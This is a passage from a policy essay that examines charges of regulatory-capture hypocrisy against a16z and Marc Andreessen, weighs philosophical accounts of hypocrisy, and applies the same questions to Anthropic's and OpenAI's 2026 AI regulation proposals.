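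Ordinary buyers would bear most of the risk once a blockchain counts as mature and the SEC's protections loosen. The theory is that buyers need less protection when nobody controls the network. They lose little if the maturity test works, but if it doesn't, someone who buys in the fifth year may know far less than a fund that has held the token since the first. The bill would also shield a16z's companies from a less friendly SEC. So whether this is corrosive capture depends mostly on how good the maturity test is, and informed people disagree about that.

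Preemption looks worse for the firm. Startups would gain because they could ignore fifty sets of rules about building models, but the largest developers would gain more from escaping the frontier safety laws, which apply mostly to them. a16z would benefit from their gains too, since, according to the Revolving Door Project, it has backed OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

The effect on newcomers is probably small where the state law already exempts them. Perault answers that exemptions are hard to write. AI startups often raise huge sums before they sell anything, so a company with a small staff can count as large if the law measures its investment or market value. This is a good argument against those thresholds, but it is less persuasive against one based on revenue, such as the $500 million threshold in the draft Great American AI Act.

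Federal control does not always keep a market open, either. a16z cites early aviation as a warning about patchworks of rules, saying that inconsistent regulation held airlines back before the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 centralized it. But the federal board that grew out of the act later controlled which airlines could enter the market. Carpenter and Moss think the board is probably the closest thing America has to a proven case of regulatory capture, although they have doubts about the proof even in this case.

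The risk of preemption would fall on the people a state rule might have protected in advance. Under a16z's plan, states could still punish harmful uses, so a victim might get justice afterwards. The blame would also tend to fall on whoever misused a model rather than on the company that built it. a16z objected to the "expansive liability" in SB 1047, and developers it has invested in would be safer under its own plan.

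Carpenter and Moss list preemption among the ways to weaken regulation. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. A borrower in a state with strict lending rules could get no benefit from them if the lender was one of those banks. Preempting state AI laws would have the same effect unless Congress passed equally strong rules, in which case it would be hard to call the result capture.

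They add that deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can reward or punish lawmakers. This argument favors a16z on the crypto bill and the failed moratorium, which both went before Congress. It is weaker for Trump's executive order on state AI laws, which bypassed Congress and which the firm reportedly helped shape.

The defense also depends on voters knowing what they are voting on. John O'Farrell, the first general partner a16z hired, disputes that they do in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (2026). He says that Leading the Future's ads against Alex Bores made little mention of AI, although the super PAC opposed him because of AI regulation. O'Farrell accepts that bad regulation is a real danger and that politicians have sometimes written ignorant rules for technology. He objects that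 his former partners are using money to frighten legislators away from the subject. If he is right, a vote against a candidate like Bores is little evidence that the public wants weaker AI laws.

### Whether an essay binds a firm

a16z could still reply that the manifesto is one man's essay, and point to the legal notice that says so. But the same notice appears under *The Little Tech Agenda*, where the founders write about "our political efforts as a firm". It can hardly mean that the firm has no view about its own political efforts.

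The firm's policy staff also rely on the founders' essays. When Frazier asked Perault to define the agenda, Perault referred listeners to the founders' post. *The Precautionary Empire* cites an earlier Andreessen essay on AI to explain why a16z built a political program. The firm may not be bound by every line of the manifesto, such as the remark about murder. But it has adopted the manifesto's opposition to regulatory capture as its own reason for lobbying, so critics can fairly hold it to that position.

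One request in the agenda is hard to reconcile even with the narrow standard. Andreessen and Horowitz want a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed abroad, against China and a "regulation-crazed EU". Google and Meta would qualify along with the startups. The program also sounds like a favor to an industry, whereas Perault says the firm wants a level playing field and no "special favors".

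How bad this is depends on what the program would contain, and the agenda has only one sentence about it. Few people would call it capture if diplomats merely pressed other countries to treat American companies fairly, but subsidies or shutting foreign competitors out of the American market would look much more like the state-protected industries Andreessen attacks.

### Andreessen's own conduct

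The distinction between Andreessen and his firm does not apply when he acts for himself. He attacks "trust and safety", yet as Axios pointed out, he helps to oversee that work as a director of Meta. Meta listed him among its directors in 2024, a few months after the manifesto. Shareholders re-elected him in May 2026 with about 96% of the votes cast, according to a company filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, and his term runs until the next annual meeting.

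Andreessen's seat on Meta's board is in real but mild tension with the manifesto. He may profit from practices he opposes, but a director oversees a company without choosing everything it does, and the law requires Meta to remove some kinds of content whatever he thinks. The seat is more awkward for the Little Tech reply, because Andreessen presents himself as the defender of startups against incumbents while helping to govern one of the biggest incumbents.

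The clearest example of hypocrisy concerns housing, not crypto or AI. In 2020 Andreessen wrote "It's Time to Build", an essay that criticized, among other things, people who block new housing near their own homes. In June 2022 he and his wife, Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, emailed officials in Atherton, their very rich California town, to state their "IMMENSE objection" to zones for apartments and townhouses (Fortune 2022, citing The Atlantic). The plan would have added 137 homes on nine lots. They warned that the new housing would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values", according to Econlib.

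There is some doubt about who wrote the email. It came from an andreessen.org address with Arrillaga-Andreessen's signature block, and a city official confirmed it was authentic, according to Vice. Bloomberg Opinion's *Marc Andreessen's Housing NIMBYism Is Losing Ground* (2022) calls the episode "housing hypocrisy" but suggests she probably wrote the email. Both names were on it, though, so unless she added his without asking, he is responsible for it too. The town council later dropped most of the apartment zones after many residents objected.

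Econlib points out that Andreessen could not defend himself by saying that America needs more housing but Atherton is the wrong place for it. Nearly everyone who opposes a building nearby can say the same, so accepting the excuse from him would mean accepting it from all the people he criticized.

The email also fits his own idea of regulatory capture better than most of what his firm has asked for. Homeowners asked the government to keep a rule that shut newcomers out, and cited their property values as a reason. Two years later, in *The Little Tech Agenda*, he and Horowitz called soaring housing prices one of the "sure signs of regulatory capture".

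## What hypocrisy would prove, and how the charge is used in AI policy

If Andreessen condemns regulatory capture while his firm practices it, then according to step 5 of the objection, his case against regulation deserves less weight. That could mean that his claims are false, that he has no right to blame others, that nobody should take his word, or that he never believed what he wrote. Hypocrisy supports some of these conclusions much better than others.

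### Whether his claims are false

Rejecting a claim because the person who makes it doesn't live by it is a fallacy called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". A doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking causes cancer.

The evidence on the manifesto's argument about nuclear power is the same whether or not Andreessen's firm, a16z, hires lobbyists. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If that is roughly right, building more plants would probably have saved more people. But Andreessen's account of why America stopped building them is too simple. Utilities were already canceling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly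 than they had expected and construction costs kept rising. Safety rules explain some of that rise, and economists disagree about how much.

### Whether he may blame others

Philosophers who write about hypocrisy mostly ask whether hypocrites lose their "standing", meaning their right to blame others. A person can lack standing to make an accusation even when the accusation is correct.

R. Jay Wallace (2010), in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons*, starts from the fact that everyone has an interest in avoiding other people's disapproval. Someone who sincerely blames others for breaking a standard is committed to examining his own conduct by it. A hypocrite exposes others to disapproval and spares himself, so he treats his own interest in avoiding it as more important than theirs. Wallace thinks this violates the equal standing of persons, which morality presupposes.

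In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller (2018) define a hypocrite as someone disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking a particular norm, with no good reason for the difference. They argue that a hypocrite forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that norm, because the right to blame rests on the equality of persons, which he implicitly rejects.

On this view, the charge of hypocrisy could hurt Andreessen less than his critics hope. If a16z practices regulatory capture and he excuses it, he loses his standing to blame Google for it but keeps his standing to attack the precautionary principle. Because of the Atherton email about apartments, he would lose his standing to blame neighbors who block housing, at least until he blames himself as well.

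Macalester Bell (2013), in *The Standing to Blame*, rejects the idea that hypocrites lose their standing to blame. By blaming a wrongdoer, even a hypocrite can tell him what he did wrong, push him to change, and defend a value in public. She accepts that hypocrisy is a fault, but a separate one that doesn't excuse the person being blamed.

Bell's view seems better suited to politics. If a big company has captured a regulator, the public benefits from hearing about it, even from a rival that has done the same. But legislators don't have to settle the dispute, because Wallace, Fritz and Miller do not claim that a hypocrite's accusations are false, and someone who isn't a hypocrite can make the same accusations.

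### Whether to take his word

Hypocrisy matters more when Andreessen or his firm asks people to take something on trust. Anyone can check a calculation he publishes, but if he only asserts the result, readers have to ask whether he would have said the same thing had it been false.

The cost of complying with AI rules is a good example. In *The Precautionary Empire*, a16z says that regulations are "often fatal" for startups, but it doesn't say what any particular AI bill would cost a company of a given size. The nearest thing to evidence is a comparison with the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed after the 2008 crisis. More than a thousand small banks have closed since the law passed. But the number of American commercial banks had already fallen from about 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 6,500 in 2010, the year it passed. Dodd-Frank may have made things worse for small banks, but the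 closures alone don't show that it did.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a bill would ruin many startups. An investors' lobbyist would warn of ruin 95% of the time if the bill would cause it and 80% of the time if it wouldn't, because the investors dislike the bill either way. Hearing the lobbyist's warning should raise the legislator's estimate to only about 54%. An independent auditor who would give the warning 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false should raise the estimate to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show how an interested party's warning can be correct and still provide very little evidence.

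Andreessen's financial interest is the reason to discount his claims, however, and a lobbyist who had never published a manifesto would deserve the same discount. Hypocrisy adds a little to this, because it suggests that his public principles are a poor guide to what his firm will do. That matters if he promises, for example, that the firm will support a future safety law.

### Whether he meant it

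Many people hear "hypocrite" as "liar". *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan et al., 2017) tested one possible explanation for this, which is that people who condemn bad behavior imply that they don't engage in it, so hypocrites send a false signal about themselves.

In five online studies, participants read short stories and judged the characters. In the first, 619 people read about transgressions such as doping in sport and cheating on a take-home exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the behavior, but only if the story didn't reveal how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning a behavior improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do it". In the third, participants judged someone who illegally downloaded music more harshly if he had condemned the practice than if he had falsely denied doing it.

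The fourth study, the most direct test of the theory, included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behavior but admitted to doing it themselves. Participants rated them no worse than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. In the fifth study, participants were not as lenient toward hypocrites who admitted to some unrelated fault.

These stories were about invented strangers and everyday misconduct, so applying them to a venture capital firm involves some guesswork. But they suggest why the legal notice under the manifesto hasn't satisfied the critics. In the notice, a16z admits to a financial interest in tokens but not to regulatory capture, which is what Andreessen condemned, so it resembles the unrelated confession in the fifth study.

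The experiments explain why people feel deceived by hypocrites, but they don't test whether hypocrites believe what they say. People often fail to live up to standards they sincerely hold. Andreessen could honestly think capture is harmful and fail to recognize it in his own firm's work, especially since he seems to use the word only for rules that shut out newcomers.

### Andreessen's own argument from motive

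Andreessen can't easily object when critics bring up his motives, because he questions his opponents' motives too. His favorite argument of this kind comes from the economist Bruce Yandle (1983), who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle considered laws against selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they closed the legal competition for a day. Yandle theorized that regulation lasts when it has both kinds of supporters, because the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for what the bootleggers want.

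In July 2023 Andreessen applied this to AI by analogy with Prohibition. The Baptists were people sincerely worried about the technology, and the bootleggers were companies that hoped to profit from rules on it. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said on a podcast quoted in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023). His spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had testified before Congress two months earlier, was among the executives who welcomed regulation. Andreessen thought it suspicious that companies would invite regulation.

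The same reasoning applies to a16z. Its essay calls crypto "a tool for the little guy" that lets people own things online without needing a big platform's permission. Some people sincerely believe that, and they are the Baptists of the crypto bill. A fund that holds billions of dollars in tokens would be the bootlegger. If a profit motive is a reason to distrust OpenAI's call for a safety law, it is also a reason to distrust a16z's call for a token law.

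Andreessen could answer that he objects to the cartel and mentions the motive only to explain how it comes about. That is reasonable, but it means judging each rule by its effects, so he would have to show that a particular AI bill creates a cartel. Yandle's theory can't show this, because it explains why politicians pass a rule rather than what the rule does. A Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness even if every bootlegger in the county supported it.

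a16z also uses the charge of hypocrisy. Its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, opens *The Precautionary Empire* with a senator who praised "the innovative spirit of American entrepreneurs" at a hearing and, later the same week, proposed a bill that McCune says would make it effectively impossible for them to compete in emerging technologies. "This isn't just hypocrisy," he writes. "It's a threat to America's future." He names neither the senator nor the bill, so nobody can check the story. Nor does the senator's behavior look very hypocritical, since a person can admire entrepreneurs and want to regulate some of them, just as Andreessen can admire markets and want a token law. McCune further claims that "legacy corporations" fund many of the advocacy groups behind AI bills in order to stifle competition, again without naming any.

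### The charge in 2026

By late 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced the accusation too. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal rules for the most advanced AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Sacks argued, as a16z does, that big labs can absorb the fixed costs and startups can't. Amodei had already written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

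VandeHei and Allen draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Businesses normally fight limits on competition, they argue, so when AI companies beg for limits, "maybe we should believe them". People usually deserve more trust when they speak against their own interests. But whether a rule is against Anthropic's interests depends on what the rule says, and a company can profit from being regulated, as Andreessen's bootleggers do.

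OpenAI faces a different version of the charge. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement, which commits participating companies to work with independent auditors. He and his wife also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that a16z helps fund. The super PAC opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". In *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, Rozen (2026) quotes Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a rival political group, who accuses some industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation". OpenAI replies that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

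OpenAI's statements about state regulation add to the confusion. Its chief strategist, Chris Lehane, describes the industry's turn to state-level lawmaking as "reverse federalism", and the company has asked California to toughen a law it once fought, while the super PAC wants Congress to override state rules. Stan argues that these positions are consistent given OpenAI's request for mandatory federal rules, because in each case the company wants to write the rules itself. That reading clears OpenAI of inconsistency but makes it look more self-interested. The personal-capacity defense is also about as weak as the claim that the manifesto is only one man's essay, because Brockman helps run the company whose safety promises he signed.

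Anthropic has also given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption, Rozen reports. That is not far below what a16z and its founders gave Leading the Future. By mid-October the Anthropic-backed group had put another $3 million into a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047, according to Hashim and Irwin. Anthropic would have to obey the state laws it is helping to protect, which is some evidence of sincerity. But its rivals would have to obey them too, and a company that already does much of what a law requires will spend less to comply than its competitors.

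The most damaging evidence against Anthropic is a draft bill it had been circulating privately in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could act. Labs could pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

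Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that it reads like business interests winning out over safety. He considers Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Charlie Bullock, who had written about the representatives' earlier draft, objected that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

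Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft translated the company's existing proposals into legal language at lawmakers' request, and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and finds it inadequate, because a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept. Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause, which it called "not precise enough". Like Andreessen, Anthropic is accused of professing a strict standard in public and asking for something more convenient in private. The accusation against Anthropic is better documented than most of those against him, because anyone can read the draft bill.

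### Amodei's plan under the same questions

The questions about gain, risk, entry and liability that apply to a16z's requests apply equally to Amodei's November plan, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls an "early outline" of legislation. Under the plan, developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside their labs. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could block training or releases.

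Anthropic might gain a lot from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for one. If every developer has to wait, the leader stays in front. But if only models that advance the frontier trigger the wait, Anthropic could lose its lead, since a rival that was catching up could keep going while Anthropic waited.

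Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of that narrower kind, but for only 14 days. A company that trained four such models in a year would keep its newest one out of this research for a total of 56 days under Anthropic's rule, and for 240 to 360 days under the law Amodei wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. But the offer isn't hypocritical, just as it isn't hypocritical to vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. A rule that binds every company puts each one at less of a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which is a bigger sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently weren't alarmed, although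 one morning's share price is weak evidence.

The risk would fall partly on people who need what AI could produce. For this reason, Andreessen argues that slowing AI down leads to deaths. Amodei has a personal reason to take that argument seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But Amodei thinks going too fast is more dangerous. The public would also be at risk if evaluators were weak, or if the government used its power over training to punish companies it disliked.

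The plan looks worst in its effect on companies trying to enter the market. Suppose the audits and evaluators cost $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 25% for one that takes in $20 million. The burden on new companies therefore depends almost entirely on which companies the law covers. In October Sacks complained that Anthropic's leaked draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and that it would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

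Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. If a rented chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. The cost will keep falling as chips improve. Congress could raise the threshold over time or exempt companies with low revenue. But exemptions have a drawback too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and modify.

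Amodei does better on liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Both positions would leave Anthropic more exposed than a16z's proposals would leave the developers a16z invests in. Still, Amodei wants developers to pay damages when they fail to take reasonable care. That standard is easier on them than strict liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product however careful it was.

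Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of requiring approval for new models. Amodei thinks both liability and approval are necessary. On this point Amodei has the better argument, whatever he stands to gain, because lawsuits come after the harm and a company that had caused a catastrophe couldn't pay for it.

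### What a legislator can do with the charge

A legislator who hears that Andreessen or Amodei is a hypocrite can start by asking for disclosure. Anthropic's draft circulated on Capitol Hill before the public saw it, and a16z's reported part in Trump's order on state AI laws became known only through the press. Committees could publish any bill text a company sends them, along with the company's name. Campaign Legal Center recommends stronger transparency rules for political spending, so voters can tell who pays for the ads they see. Such rules would cover both a16z and Anthropic.

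The next step is to find evidence from people who don't profit from the answer. The Congressional Budget Office already estimates what many bills would cost private companies, and a committee could ask it to report the cost to a firm with twelve employees separately from the cost to Google. Few experts on advanced AI are disinterested, since many work for the labs or for groups the labs fund. If no neutral expert is available, a legislator can at least ask a16z and Anthropic to criticize each other's figures, because each has a reason to find the other's mistakes.

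Legislators can also judge the text of a rule without knowing who wrote it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants AI regulated without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, and reading their proposals closely is one way to do that. The clause that let labs pay their own evaluators needed licensing standards whether the motive behind it was greed or haste. To check whether a maturity test for crypto tokens would stop insiders from unloading them on uninformed buyers, a senator can ask for examples of tokens that would pass.
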